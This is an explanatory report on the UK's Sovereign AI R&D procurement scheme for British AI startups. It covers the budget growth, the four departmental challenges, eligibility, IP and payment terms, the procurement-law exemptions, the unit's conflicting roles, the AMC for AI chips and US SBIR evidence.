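# The UK's Sovereign AI procurement competition for startups

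## What did the UK government launch?

The Sovereign AI R&D Procurement Scheme is a British government programme that pays startups and other small companies to develop artificial intelligence for the public sector and test it there. Sovereign AI, a government unit that has invested in British AI companies since April 2026, runs the scheme. Ministers opened the first four competitions on 31 August 2026 and announced the first two winners on 2 December. The budget is up to £180 million, and the two winning contracts total £5.1 million.

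Each competition starts from a problem that a public body already has. Companies propose technology that might solve it, and the government pays the companies with the most promising proposals to build a working version and test it in real conditions. Each company keeps the intellectual property it creates and may sell the result to anyone. The government promises nothing beyond the test, so a company can do the work well and still never see its technology in wider government use, as Salvador pointed out in *UK opens first challenges under £100 million AI procurement scheme* (2026).

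### The August announcement

John Healey, the UK's Chancellor of the Exchequer (finance minister), announced the competitions at a meeting of G20 finance ministers and central bank governors in North Carolina. He had held the post since July, when *Ministerial Appointments* (2026) listed a largely new cabinet. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said the British state spends billions of pounds a year on products and services, and that the scheme would open some of that spending to British AI founders.

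The government's press release, *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026), combined a public-service aim with an industrial one. Ministers wanted shorter NHS waiting lists, better patient care and stronger cyber and national security. They also wanted "strategically important" AI companies to start and grow in the UK, then sell abroad. The government argued that smaller firms with good ideas often cannot bid for public contracts because they lack the turnover, cash reserves or track record of larger rivals. The scheme drops those tests. ITPro's *Government launches AI competition to help UK firms improve public services* linked the industrial aim to a fear that startups will leave the UK. It cited a 2025 Founders Forum Group report in which one in three startups said they were actively considering moving their headquarters abroad.

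The two aims can conflict. A hospital trying only to shorten its waiting list would buy the best system on the market, wherever the maker came from. The scheme admits only UK-registered startups and small or medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) that build AI capabilities in the UK, so departments accept a narrower choice of supplier in return for a stronger domestic industry. Departments benefit from this trade-off only if some of the companies end up with products the departments would have wanted anyway.

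Four public-sector problems, which the government calls challenges, opened on the first day:

- With the Department of Health and Social Care, firms will build systems that automate NHS workflows, coordinate care or support decisions across health services.
- With the Ministry of Defence, firms will connect data and advanced AI models across military systems, down to equipment for soldiers fighting on foot.
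- With the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade and the Scaling Inference Lab of ARIA, the government's agency for high-risk research, firms will develop hardware or software that gets more work out of public AI computers.
- With the National Cyber Security Centre, firms will develop ways to judge and reduce the risks of AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out a series of actions with some independence.

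The challenges on this list only loosely match the official title's promise to "fix public services". Patients will see the results of the NHS challenge if it goes well. Defence is a public service only in a broad sense, and the computing challenge is meant to lower costs for the researchers and businesses that use public machines. The work on AI agents also extends beyond the public sector, since the government hopes it will make agents safer to adopt across the economy. The first two contracts followed the same pattern, with one going to the defence technology company Arondite and the other to Doubleword, which makes AI models cheaper to run. By 2 December, ministers had announced no NHS winner.

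### Demonstrators, readiness levels and R&D contracts

The winners have to produce a demonstrator, a working version of a technology that users test in real conditions before any wider deployment. Suppose a firm has software that predicts which patients can go home tomorrow. It has run well on old hospital records, but no ward has ever relied on it. A demonstrator would have staff on a few wards use it for some months, with their real patients and existing computer systems, and would measure whether beds came free any sooner. Sovereign AI's *Making procurement work for Britain's AI startups* (2026) describes the purpose as moving founders from "we think this could work" to "we've proved it works".

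The scheme takes projects at technology readiness levels (TRLs) 4 to 8. NASA devised the TRL scale for space hardware, and funding bodies now use it widely. It runs from level 1, where someone has observed the basic principles, to level 9, where the technology has proved itself in ordinary use. At level 4 the main parts work together in a laboratory, at level 6 a prototype works in a realistic setting, at level 7 it works in the setting where people will use it, and at level 8 the system is complete and has passed its tests. A company with a laboratory prototype and one with a nearly finished product would therefore both count as demonstrator-stage. The scheme does not fund the final step from level 8 to level 9.

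The legal form is an R&D contract, in which the state pays a firm to develop and test something new. The government cannot make an ordinary purchase because the product does not exist yet or has not been shown to do the job. A grant could fund the work, and Sovereign AI also gives grants. The Sovereign AI Fund's *Sovereign AI Strategic Assets Grants Programme* offers companies, universities and research organisations £1 million to £9 million to build datasets or automated laboratories. But a grant supports a project the recipient proposed, and the funder does not become a customer. Under an R&D contract, a public body sets the problem, the firm must do the agreed work, and the government gets a licence to use the results. The firm gets revenue and a customer it can name to the next buyer, which may be worth as much to a young company as the money.

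### The unit behind the scheme

Liz Kendall, then Technology Secretary, launched Sovereign AI on 16 April 2026 at the offices of Wayve, a British self-driving company. The government gave the unit, chaired by James Wise, £500 million and described it as a venture capital fund "with the muscle of the state behind it". The launch press release, *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing* (2026), justified the fund by arguing that Britain depends on a small number of foreign technology companies for AI that matters to its economy and security, and that it loses its own promising firms just as they begin to succeed.

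The unit buys shares in young companies, as venture funds do. Its first investment was in Callosum, whose software lets different kinds of computer chip work together as one system. The rest of what it offers would be hard for a private fund to provide.

Computing time is the most valuable form of support for many AI firms. In April the unit offered up to one million GPU hours per startup on the AI Research Resource (AIRR), the UK's public AI computing capacity, which includes the Isambard-AI and Dawn supercomputers. A GPU is the type of chip that does most AI computing, and a million GPU hours is roughly equivalent to running 114 GPUs nonstop for a year. Six startups received time in the first round: Prima Mente, Cosine, Cursive, Twig Bio, Odyssey and Doubleword. In exchange, several of the six gave the unit a right of first refusal on future investments.

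Doubleword therefore already had the unit's support when it applied for a procurement contract. The unit's staff assess the bids alongside staff from the relevant departments and independent technical experts, and there is no sign of anything improper. Still, a unit that can be a company's investor, supplier of computing power and customer at the same time has reasons to want that company to look successful. Evidence from users in the departments will deserve more weight than the unit's own account of how a test went.

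Sovereign AI also pays for shared resources that startups need but no single startup would build. In April it announced £282 million for R&D support, beginning with a call for new datasets. Companies that received investment were to get visa decisions within a working day and an initial ten free visas for research staff. The unit has since added a scheme that refunds visa costs, open to some of the companies it supports in other ways, including through procurement.

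Procurement was the least developed part of the offer at the April launch, mentioned only as "early procurement opportunities" in a list of practical help. By December it had become one of the main ways for companies to join the programme. The unit's web page, *Sovereign AI's Offer Beyond Investment*, listed the first rounds for computing time and for datasets and laboratories as closed, while the procurement scheme was still open to applications. Neither the April nor the August announcement makes clear whether the procurement money comes out of the original £500 million.

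Sovereign AI started under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, dissolved in July 2026. According to the Institute for Government, a think tank, science and innovation went to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, digital matters to the culture department, and AI to the Cabinet Office and a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The official fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), does not name Sovereign AI. It lists AI strategy and the public sector's adoption of AI among the responsibilities that moved to the Cabinet Office. But the business department took over help for starting and growing innovative firms, which is a fair description of what Sovereign AI does.

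The unit probably sits in the Cabinet Office, which published the first awards. The division between the two departments is less clear than it looks, because Narayan works across both as a minister, as Penketh reported in *All change in government departments for the tech sector* for BCS, the professional body for computing. If the unit is in the Cabinet Office, that could help the scheme later, because the department now leads on AI adoption across the civil service. The officials who run the tests would work alongside those who could spread a successful system.

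### How the budget grew

Sovereign AI first asked companies what such a scheme should look like. In an April 2026 notice, listed as *Request for Information* on the tender-tracking website Stotles, officials valued the scheme at £80 million and asked for replies by 16 May. They were considering contracts of up to £5 million each, lasting 12 to 24 months. By the launch in August, the total had risen to £100 million and the maximum contract had doubled to £10 million, although the unit expected most to be worth between £1 million and £3 million.

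The next increase was much larger, but the government publicised it less. An earlier version of Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment*, from about the time of a briefing for suppliers on 7 September, still advertised up to £100 million. On 2 December the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026) referred to a £180 million programme, as though the figure were already familiar. So the budget grew by 80% at some point in those three months. The increase most likely came on 24 October, when HM Treasury published *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), a package partly about helping British AI firms grow, but this is a guess from the dates. The reason for the increase is unclear, though it cannot have been the scheme's results, because no company had yet completed a demonstration.

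All three figures are maximums. Sovereign AI gives the total as "up to" £180 million, which covers the whole lifetime of the scheme, including challenges not yet announced. Salvador stressed at the launch that the government had not committed to spending the full amount on the first four challenges. The only two contracts so far, announced on 2 December, are worth £3.1 million for Arondite and £2 million for Doubleword, about 3% of the total. At £1 million to £3 million each, the full budget would pay for between 60 and 180 contracts.

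The government has so far awarded £5.1 million of the £180 million it intends to spend, or about 3%. That small share mainly shows how early the competition is. The first application deadline was 1 October, and the government announced that round's winners about two months later.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 April 2026 | Liz Kendall launches Sovereign AI with £500 million |
| April 2026 | Sovereign AI asks companies for views on an £80 million procurement scheme |
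| 16 May 2026 | Deadline for companies' replies |
| 22 July 2026 | The government publishes its plan to break up the technology department |
| 31 August 2026 | John Healey announces the first four challenges, with up to £100 million |
| 7 September 2026 | Sovereign AI briefs potential suppliers |
| 1 October 2026 | First deadline for applications |
| 2 December 2026 | Kanishka Narayan announces the first two winners; the budget now stands at £180 million |
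| 7 December 2026 | Second round due to open |

*Doubleword and Arondite win first contracts under £180m Sovereign AI scheme* (Wraight, 2026) gives 7 December as the opening date for the second round. Under the original August timetable, that round would have closed on 1 December and a third on 1 February 2027. The government appears to have delayed the second round.

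## How does a company win a contract, and on what terms?

A company first joins a list of approved suppliers, then submits a full proposal for one of the four challenges. A successful company signs an R&D contract worth between £250,000 and £10 million.

### Who can apply

An applicant must be registered in the UK and build its AI there. The second condition matters more, because founders living abroad can easily register a UK company and foreign firms can easily register a subsidiary. The Cabinet Office says Arondite and Doubleword will both do all of their project development in the UK.

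The Procurement Act 2023, the main law on how British public bodies buy things, defines an SME as a supplier with fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of up to £44 million or a balance sheet of up to £38 million. If the scheme uses the same definition, the big consultancies, defence manufacturers and Google DeepMind cannot apply. Startups could grow considerably and still qualify. Arondite, for example, tripled its staff to 80 during 2026 and expects to employ around 150 people by summer 2027, still well under the staff limit.

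Neither condition concerns ownership, so a London startup with mostly American investors can apply on the same terms as one that its founders own outright. This is realistic, since many British startups raise money abroad, but it fits poorly with the aim of depending less on foreign technology companies. A foreign company could also buy a winner after the test. Ministers can review and block takeovers in sensitive fields, including AI, under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, but only to protect national security. The sale of a company that makes hospital scheduling software would probably go through.

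The scheme drops tests of turnover, trading history, net assets and cash reserves, which can be strict. Under the regulations that the Procurement Act replaced, a public body could require bidders to have a yearly turnover of up to twice the contract's value, so a company bidding for £2 million of work might have needed £4 million a year in sales.

Buyers have good reason to test a supplier's finances, because a supplier that runs out of money can leave a public service with a system nobody maintains. The danger is smaller in a trial. If the supplier of a hospital pilot fails, the ward can usually go back to its old way of working, and the government loses what it has paid so far. Dropping the tests makes sense for demonstrators, but a hospital that later wants to depend on the product every day will have to check the supplier's finances.

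### From the supplier list to the award

Salvador reported that companies must join the approved list before they can submit a full proposal. Officials can therefore assess a company separately from its idea and turn away ineligible companies before they spend weeks on a proposal. A company that loses in one round presumably does not have to prove its eligibility again in the next.

A company that discovers the procurement scheme a week before a deadline could have very little time for the full application after submitting the short eligibility form. The Sovereign AI Fund warned applicants about the same problem in Sovereign AI's separate grants programme, which also starts with one.

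The full proposal has to answer one of the government's challenges. The scheme's terms suggest that it must also say what the technology does, how far the company has tested it, where the demonstration would take place, and how much of the budget would go on R&D. A company that wants money in advance also has to explain why it needs it.

The assessors bring different knowledge. A department's staff know whether a proposal deals with the real problem and whether a hospital or army unit could host the test. Independent experts can judge whether the technology is likely to work. Sovereign AI has its own interest in whether the company could grow into a large business.

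The scoring determines how much each opinion counts. According to *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*, the assessors work from published competition criteria, and the competition guidance sets out the assessment process. Neither the press release nor the scheme's web page lists the criteria or their weights. If commercial growth carried 40% of the marks in the NHS challenge, for example, a company with excellent export prospects could beat one whose product hospital staff preferred.

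Sovereign AI lists the four criteria it used to give startups time on public supercomputers: strategic relevance to UK capability, a path to scaling up, technical quality and research ambition, and a real need for computing power. The first two are about the company's value to British industry. A department paying for a demonstrator would also want to know whether the product will solve its problem.

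Judging by the dates, the second round appears to have been delayed. Some companies may have applied by the original deadline of 1 December, in which case the round opening on 7 December would be the third in the August timetable. A delay is the simpler explanation, and Wraight calls the December round the second.

A delay would have had the clear benefit of letting companies see who had won the first round, and for what, before submitting second-round proposals. Ministers announced the first winners on 2 December, a day after the original second-round deadline. The government described the first competitions as a test of its delivery model, but under the old timetable neither officials nor bidders could have learned much from that test before the second round closed.

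The last closing date in the August timetable is 1 February 2027. If that is the next one, companies will have eight weeks to apply, including Christmas, compared with about a month in the first round. If the assessors take as long as they did then, a company applying on 1 February would hear in early April.

### Contract sizes and what the money can buy

Sovereign AI expects most contracts to be worth £1 million to £3 million, but they can range from £250,000 to £10 million. The minimum would pay for two or three engineers for a year.

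At least half of each contract's value must go directly on R&D services, Salvador reported. In practice, this means paying people to design, adapt and test the technology. The other half can presumably cover costs such as equipment, computing time and existing software. The rule matters most in the computing challenge, where companies may offer new hardware. A company that asked for £2 million and planned to spend £1.2 million of it on ready-made chips would break the rule.

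Several terms changed between the April request for information, which Stotles reproduces, and the launch.

| Term | April 2026 proposal | Scheme as launched |
|---|---|---|
| Contract size | Up to £5 million | £250,000 to £10 million, most £1–3 million |
| Length | 12 to 24 months, depending on the project | 18 months for Doubleword's contract |
| Subject | One of Sovereign AI's five focus areas, with further challenges from departments | Challenges set with departments, four at launch |
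| Output | A demonstrator that proves the concept, with a clear route to customers | A demonstrator at readiness levels 4 to 8 |
| Firm's rights | Owns background and foreground IP | Owns the IP it creates in the project |
| Government's rights | May use the foreground IP | Licence to use outputs, data and results for public-sector purposes |

The new limits on what companies can propose probably affect more of them than the higher maximum, which is the most visible change. In April, officials were considering letting companies propose their own projects within a focus area, alongside specific problems set by departments. By August, companies had to address one of four problems, so a startup with a promising system for the electricity grid or for scientific research had nothing to apply for. Energy, transport and scientific discovery were all on the April list of possible topics, and the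 government has promised further challenges.

An advantage of the narrower scheme is that when a department has helped to write the problem, someone there should want the answer. A company that brings its own idea may run a successful trial and then find that no official has a budget for it, or even much interest. The narrower scheme's drawback is that officials have to know in advance which problems AI could solve, and in a fast-moving field some of the best ideas will be for things they have not thought of.

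### Who owns the results

The winner owns the foreground IP, meaning whatever it creates during the project. It also keeps its background IP, the software, models and know-how it already had. The government gets a licence but no share of later sales. The April notice stated that the government did not intend to capture any economic value from the IP.

These terms may matter more to a startup than the size of the contract. Investors in a software company are mostly buying its IP, and they would hesitate if a ministry owned an important part of the product.

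The government's licence may be worth less than it appears, because new software is often useless without the older software it is built on. For example, Arondite will add two new capabilities to Cobalt, a platform it built earlier and already supplies to parts of the armed forces. The additions are foreground IP, while Cobalt is background IP. A right to use the additions would do little for a military unit that had no right to use Cobalt.

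The exact wording of each licence therefore determines whether a department can keep running the whole demonstrator after the contract ends. The April proposal gave the government rights over foreground IP only. The launched terms cover "outputs, data and results", which could be broader, since a working demonstrator is an output and contains both foreground and background IP. A department that can keep running the demonstrator has time to decide what to do next, but one that can't may have to switch off a useful system or negotiate with the only company that can supply it.

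A similar question applies to data. A company that tests its software on NHS wards will learn which predictions were right and which ones nurses ignored, and will use that knowledge to improve the product it sells elsewhere. The NHS provides the patients, staff time and records. In return, it gets a licence and, if all goes well, a better service, but no discount on the finished product unless the contract includes one.

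### Finding the cash: an illustrative example

A profitable contract can still bankrupt a small company that has to pay salaries before the customer pays. Sovereign AI says upfront payments may be available where "genuine cash-flow constraints" would otherwise make it hard for a smaller company to take part. The company has to make the case for an upfront payment.

In a hypothetical 18-month contract worth £2 million, the same length and value as Doubleword's, the company spends the money evenly, about £111,000 a month, and makes no profit. It invoices for one-sixth of the total, about £333,000, at the end of each quarter, and the government pays a month later. This payment schedule is an assumption and is not based on Doubleword's actual terms.

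The first payment arrives at the end of month 4, when the company has spent £444,000 and received nothing. The payment covers three of those four months, so the company is still £111,000 short, and the shortfall climbs back to £444,000 before each of the next four payments. The company therefore needs other funding equal to 22% of the contract's value for most of the project. If the government takes a further month to pay, the peak shortfall rises to £556,000.

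Suppose the government pays £400,000, a fifth of the total, on the first day. The effect depends on how it recovers that money. It could reduce all six quarterly payments equally, to £267,000 each. Or it could pay the normal quarterly amount for as long as possible, so that the whole reduction falls on the last two payments.

| Just before the payment in | Shortfall with no upfront payment | Shortfall with £400,000 upfront, recovered evenly | Shortfall with £400,000 upfront, recovered at the end |
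|---|---|---|---|
| Month 4 | £444,000 | £44,000 | £44,000 |
| Month 7 | £444,000 | £111,000 | £44,000 |
| Month 10 | £444,000 | £178,000 | £44,000 |
| Month 13 | £444,000 | £244,000 | £44,000 |
| Month 16 | £444,000 | £311,000 | £44,000 |

With even recovery, the upfront payment nearly removes the shortfall at the start, but it then grows to £311,000 by month 16, which a founder who looked only at the first few months could miss. With late recovery, the company never needs more than £44,000 of its own money, but the government carries more risk, because for most of the project it has paid £400,000 for work the company has not yet done. If the company collapses in month 15, the government may not get that money back.

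Without an upfront payment, borrowing to cover the whole gap at 12% a year would cost about £50,000, or 2.5% of the contract. The bigger difficulty is that many startups could not get the loan at any reasonable rate, because they have little property to offer a bank as security. They would have to use their investors' money, which they may have raised for something else, or sell more shares. Without upfront payments, the scheme would therefore favour startups that had already raised plenty of money from investors.

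British public spending rules generally discourage paying in advance because the buyer loses its easiest way to insist on good work, so companies have to justify requesting an advance. A sensible compromise would be several smaller advances, each due when the company reaches an agreed milestone. This would keep the amount the government has at risk small and spare the company from waiting a quarter and a month for money to pay its staff.

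### How the government can limit the contracts to UK companies

A British department normally could not close a competition of this size to foreign companies. The UK belongs to the World Trade Organization's Government Procurement Agreement, whose members, including the United States, Japan and the EU, open many of their public contracts to each other's suppliers. The Procurement Act puts this into British law. When a trade agreement covers a contract, the buyer may not treat a supplier from a partner country (a "treaty state supplier") worse than a British one.

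Departments can reserve contracts for UK suppliers only below a threshold, which is about £135,000 for services that central government buys. The scheme's smallest contract is nearly twice that. Above the threshold, the Act as Parliament passed it in 2023 lets buyers reserve some contracts for organisations that employ disabled or disadvantaged people and for certain staff-run public service organisations. It has no similar provision for startups or British companies in general.

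R&D services intended to benefit the public are exempt from the Act's main rules under paragraph 22 of Schedule 2. The trade agreement allows this exemption because the UK's commitments on services cover only the types of service it has listed, and R&D is not on the list. A department buying exempt R&D can therefore decide who may compete.

The scheme very probably uses this exemption, although neither the launch press release nor the scheme's web page names a legal basis. The design fits the exemption closely, because the contracts are for R&D before a product reaches the market and at least half of the money must go on R&D services. The April notice also said that the government's right to use foreground IP was partly "to ensure adherence to procurement law". No other route would easily cover all four challenges.

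The technology department, where Sovereign AI started, had recently used the exemption for a similar programme. Tender Tracker's *AI Tutoring Tools Pioneer Programme* (2026) records an April 2026 notice for up to eight identical contracts with an estimated total value of £2.4 million, or about £300,000 each if the department awarded them all. The award notice on Stotles cites paragraph 22 and states that the contracts are not subject to the Act. Officials still held a competition, with one stage to admit companies and two to judge their bids, and borrowed some of the Act's procedures. Sovereign AI's combination of a supplier list and a full assessment is similar.

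The Act also has an exemption for national security, which might cover parts of the defence challenge but would be hard to apply to software for hospital appointments. A minister cannot use it simply because they prefer British AI. The UK government's *PPN 025 Protecting the UK's national security through public procurement Guidance* says that buyers must respect the UK's trade agreements when they use the exemption, and that suppliers from close trading partners will remain important.

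The R&D exemption has limits that matter for software, because the UK opens computer services to foreign bidders under the trade agreement. Developing and testing a new method of forecasting hospital discharges is R&D, but installing a nearly finished product on twenty wards and training the staff looks much more like an ordinary computer service, even if everyone involved calls it a demonstrator. The requirement to spend at least half on R&D is probably meant to keep contracts within the exemption. The European Commission has used a similar majority rule for pre-commercial procurement, its model for buying R&D.

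Projects at readiness level 8 are the hardest to defend as R&D, because the system is already complete. A foreign company could argue that the government was buying a product and had wrongly excluded the company from bidding. A lawsuit seems unlikely, since few companies would pay lawyers to contest a £2 million trial contract abroad. The argument becomes much more serious when a department wants to buy the finished product, because the sums are larger and the R&D exemption no longer applies.

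Under the Subsidy Control Act 2022, public support is a subsidy if it comes from public resources, gives particular businesses an economic advantage, and could affect competition, trade or investment. A business gets no such advantage when the government pays it on terms it could reasonably expect to find in the market. An R&D contract with a fair price reached through competition is therefore usually not a subsidy.

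The scheme's generous terms make this less certain. A private customer that paid the whole cost of developing a new system would often want to own it, or at least to stop its competitors from using it. The government asks for neither. It also offers upfront payments and, as far as its announcements show, charges no interest on them. In the example above, a £400,000 advance recovered evenly would be worth about £46,000 to a company that otherwise had to borrow at 12%. Companies may accept a lower price because they keep the IP, and competition from several strong bidders would push them to. If only one company submits a credible proposal, its price is less likely to reflect the value of the IP it keeps.

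The consequences would be manageable in any case, because British law allows subsidies as long as the public body has considered whether the benefits outweigh the harm to competition. The body must also publish the larger ones. Sovereign AI could probably justify a modest subsidy to a startup developing technology the public sector needs. Skipping the assessment would be the greater legal risk.

### Sovereign AI's conflicting roles

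Sovereign AI helps judge bids from companies it already supports, so a startup with no connection to the unit may reasonably wonder whether it has the same chance. Of the two winners so far, Doubleword had computing time from the unit and Arondite did not, so the awards do not show whether supported companies have an advantage.

Doubleword probably had an advantage because it had already worked on Isambard-AI, where, according to the Cabinet Office, it tripled the machine's efficiency at producing AI output. The computing challenge asks companies to get more out of public machines, so results from one of them are excellent evidence, and an honest assessor could have awarded Doubleword the contract because of them. But a rival with equally good software and no access to Isambard-AI could not have produced the same evidence.

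If there was unfairness, it started when the unit chose who got computing time, months before anyone assessed a procurement bid. That round has closed, so a newcomer cannot easily catch up. The simplest remedy would be to give every serious bidder in the computing challenge a short trial of the same task on the same machine and compare the results. The government would also learn more from this than from a written proposal.

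The unit's financial interest depends on what it already owns. If it holds shares in a bidder, it gains directly from awarding a £2 million contract, because the contract makes those shares more valuable. Several of the companies that received computing time rather than investment gave the unit a right of first refusal, which is a right to be offered a future investment before others. A contract would raise such a company's value and could make that investment more expensive, so on financial grounds alone the unit might prefer to wait. Officials also have a reputational reason to award the contract, since they will want a company they picked in April to succeed by December, and this may influence them more than share prices.

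The government has described a few safeguards, including the outside assessors and the published criteria. The unit also carries out due diligence on companies that receive investment or computing time, and expects them to obey the law, including copyright law. Due diligence protects the public from backing a dishonest company, but it doesn't help competing bidders. A rule barring officials who manage a company's investment or computing time from judging its bid would help them more, but the launch press release and the scheme's web page don't mention one. On an earlier version of the page, Sovereign AI invited companies to apply for computing time "alongside other programmes in a single submission", which is convenient for founders but makes it harder to keep the decisions separate.

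The legal route makes this omission more important. In an ordinary procurement, the Act requires a public body to look for conflicts of interest, deal with them, and assess them in writing. A losing bidder receives an explanation of its marks, usually has a short period to object before the contract is signed, and can sue for damages. If the contracts are exempt, none of this applies automatically. Officials are still bound by the civil service's impartiality rules, and a company could still ask a court to review whether the decision was lawful. Few startups would pay for a court case, particularly against a government they hoped to sell to.

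Sovereign AI could adopt the same protections voluntarily, as the technology department did with some of the Act's procedures in its tutoring programme. It could give the department and the independent experts the final decision whenever a bidder already has the unit's money or computing time. It could also publish how many companies applied in each round, how many of them it already supported, and what share of supported and unsupported companies won. Supported companies might well win more often, since the unit was trying to choose good ones. But if they won much more often than expected from the independent experts' marks, the other bidders would have reason to complain.

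## Why buy from startups instead of giving them grants, and does it work?

The UK government already gives grants to AI companies. The Sovereign AI Fund expects to award up to £160 million in grants for datasets and automated laboratories over four years, close to the £180 million maximum for the procurement scheme. Procurement is therefore worth the extra effort only if a contract does something for companies or public services that a grant can't.

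American studies support funding small companies early and letting them propose their own ideas. The British evidence on R&D contracts is weaker. Nobody has managed to quantify what public services gain from these contracts, even though that gain is the main reason to choose a contract over a grant.

### What a startup gets from an early customer

Departments prefer products that have already worked somewhere similar, and a new company can't show that until a department buys from it. Officials have reason to be careful because a failed system can disrupt essential services and bring political scrutiny (Business Quarter, *UK opens £100m AI procurement drive*, 2026).

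The way public bodies write tenders can also shut new companies out. *Overcoming Legal Barriers for the Uptake of Innovation Procurement in the EU* (2025), by the European Commission's expert group on innovation procurement, criticises tenders that specify a solution in detail when they should describe the problem. For example, a hospital that asks for 200 licences for a bed-management dashboard rules out a company whose software would make the dashboard unnecessary.

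An R&D contract avoids both obstacles. Companies earn revenue without selling shares, and Sovereign AI expects the credibility of having a government customer to help them sell in other markets.

The test site is probably the most valuable part, because even a startup with £50 million in the bank can't put its software on a hospital ward or in an army unit without permission, staff time and access to data. A grant pays for engineers, but the company still has to find a willing hospital by itself.

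Investors can take either a grant or a contract as a sign that experts thought well of the technology, but only a contract suggests that a large customer may want to buy it.

The idea that the state should be an early customer is older than Sovereign AI. Matt Clifford, the technology investor who wrote the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), made "becoming a great customer" one of its principles. He argued that public purchasing could both improve services and help British AI companies, but warned that this would take "radical change, especially in procurement".

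### Four ways for the state to pay

The choice between instruments is largely a choice about who loses money when a technology fails.

Smart Grants, a long-running programme of the national agency Innovate UK, pay part of the cost of a small company's R&D project, and the company pays the rest. Both lose the money they put in if the project fails, but if it succeeds, the state gets no product or shares and benefits only indirectly, through taxes and jobs. When the state buys an equity stake, it shares the gains and losses with the other owners, but owning shares doesn't give government departments the right to use the company's product.

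With an R&D contract, the state pays for agreed work even if the work shows that the idea is no good. The company's main risks are that the project costs more than the agreed price and that nobody buys the product afterwards.

An advance market commitment (AMC) is a promise, made before a product exists, to buy it if it meets a set standard. If the company never meets the standard, the state pays nothing and the company's investors lose their money. The state risks having to buy a product that met the standard but has since been overtaken by a cheaper rival.

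| Instrument | When the state pays | Who loses if the technology fails | What the state gets if it works | British example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | During the project | The state, and the company for its own share | Indirect benefits such as tax revenue | Smart Grants |
| Equity stake | When it buys the shares | The state and the other shareholders | Part of the company's value | Sovereign AI's stake in Callosum |
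| R&D contract | As the company does the work, or partly in advance | Mainly the state | A tested demonstrator and a licence | Arondite, Doubleword |
| AMC | When the product meets the standard | The company and its investors | The product | Fractile, OLIX, Lumai |

An advance market commitment (AMC) saves taxpayers less than it seems to. Suppose a chip costs £10 million to develop and has an even chance of working. If the government funds the development through R&D contracts, it spends £10 million on each attempt, which averages £20 million for each chip that works. Under an AMC, it pays nothing for the failures. But investors will put up the £10 million only if a success would earn them at least £20 million, plus something for the risk, and the government's price has to cover that.

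The main advantage of an AMC is that it makes companies act on what they know. If a company's engineers privately think their chip has a one in ten chance of succeeding, the company can still accept an R&D contract. It would struggle to justify the AMC to its investors, because a one in ten chance of earning £20 million is worth only £2 million.

AMCs have two drawbacks. A promise to pay later doesn't help a company that can't raise the £10 million. Officials also have to write the standard in advance. They can do this for a chip by specifying its speed, power use and price. A standard for software meant to help a hospital ward run better would be much harder to write, because the result depends so much on how the staff use it. An R&D contract therefore suits the NHS challenge better.

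### The AMC for British AI chips

Liz Kendall, then Technology Secretary, announced a £100 million advance market commitment (AMC) for AI hardware in November 2025. According to *UK government will buy tech to boost AI sector* (Smyth and Heikkilä, 2025), the technology department would promise to buy British chips for inference (running a trained AI model to produce output) once they met set performance standards.

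Kendall's model was the government's purchase of COVID vaccines. The comparison fits only partly, because in 2020 ministers ordered doses from several manufacturers before anyone knew which would work, and paid partly upfront. The state therefore carried part of the risk of failure, whereas a pure advance market commitment leaves all of it with the manufacturer.

In June 2026, RCR Wireless' *UK pumps money into sovereign AI* (2026) reported on a wider £1.1 billion hardware plan that included support for British chip companies. The AMC contracts followed in December. Fractile, OLIX and Lumai won contracts worth £146.8 million, nearly 50% more than Kendall's original figure, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million* (7 December 2026). Ministers expect the deal to create 450 jobs.

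The three companies are looking for alternatives to GPUs, which use a lot of power and give off a lot of heat. One approach uses light. Fractile and Lumai both said their hardware would go to the AI Research Resource, so the state has a definite use for it. Clifford recommended in the UK government's 2025 plan expanding this public computing capacity at least twentyfold by 2030 and buying from a range of hardware suppliers to avoid depending on one.

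The three chip companies' AMC contracts average about £49 million each, while the scheme's first two R&D contracts, with Arondite and Doubleword, average £2.6 million. Some gap is to be expected because developing a chip costs far more than running a software trial, but the government has committed almost 30 times as much in total to the chip companies.

The promise protects taxpayers only if officials are willing to reject a chip that misses the standard. Rejecting one would be easy if the promise were open to any company, because another company might make a better chip. It is harder when the promise covers three companies whose success ministers have already celebrated. The state also owns part of two of them, so refusing their chips would reduce the value of its own shares. Sovereign AI invested in OLIX in a fundraising round announced in August, and in Fractile in November.

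### What American awards achieved

The United States has funded small companies in this way since 1982. Under the Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) programme, 11 federal agencies hold competitions. Winners first get a small Phase 1 award to show that their idea is feasible, and can then apply for a larger Phase 2 award to develop it.

The effect of such awards is hard to measure because agencies try to choose good companies, so winners might have done better than losers even without the award. Sabrina Howell, an economist at New York University, used Department of Energy records to separate the award's effect from that of selection. Officials had ranked the applicants in each competition and given awards to those above a cutoff. A company just above the cutoff was probably about as promising as one just below it, so a sudden jump in later success at the cutoff is good evidence that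 the award made the difference. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design.

Howell's 2019 report for the Department of Energy used applications from 1995 to 2013. *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014), an early version of the research, found that an award raised a company's chance of getting venture capital from 10% to 19%. *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) also found that an early award roughly doubled this chance, and found large gains in patents and revenue. Companies short of cash benefited most.

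Howell reported in NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy* that Phase 1 awards, usually about $150,000, had strong effects, but the $1 million Phase 2 awards had no measurable effect except a small one on patents. This is partly because almost 40% of Phase 1 winners never applied for Phase 2 money, and a disproportionate number of these had raised venture capital. The rules apparently discouraged them from applying, since a company could not change its business strategy or let investors own more than half of it.

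This is a concern for the British scheme, whose contracts look more like Phase 2 awards in size and purpose. The smallest contract allowed is about twice the size of a typical Phase 1 award. However, the British rules allow companies that are majority-owned by investors, so strong applicants have less reason not to apply.

Howell also concluded that the energy awards helped because they paid for prototypes, and that investors were probably not treating them as a mark of quality. If the same is true in Britain, the prestige of a government contract will matter less than the chance to build and test something.

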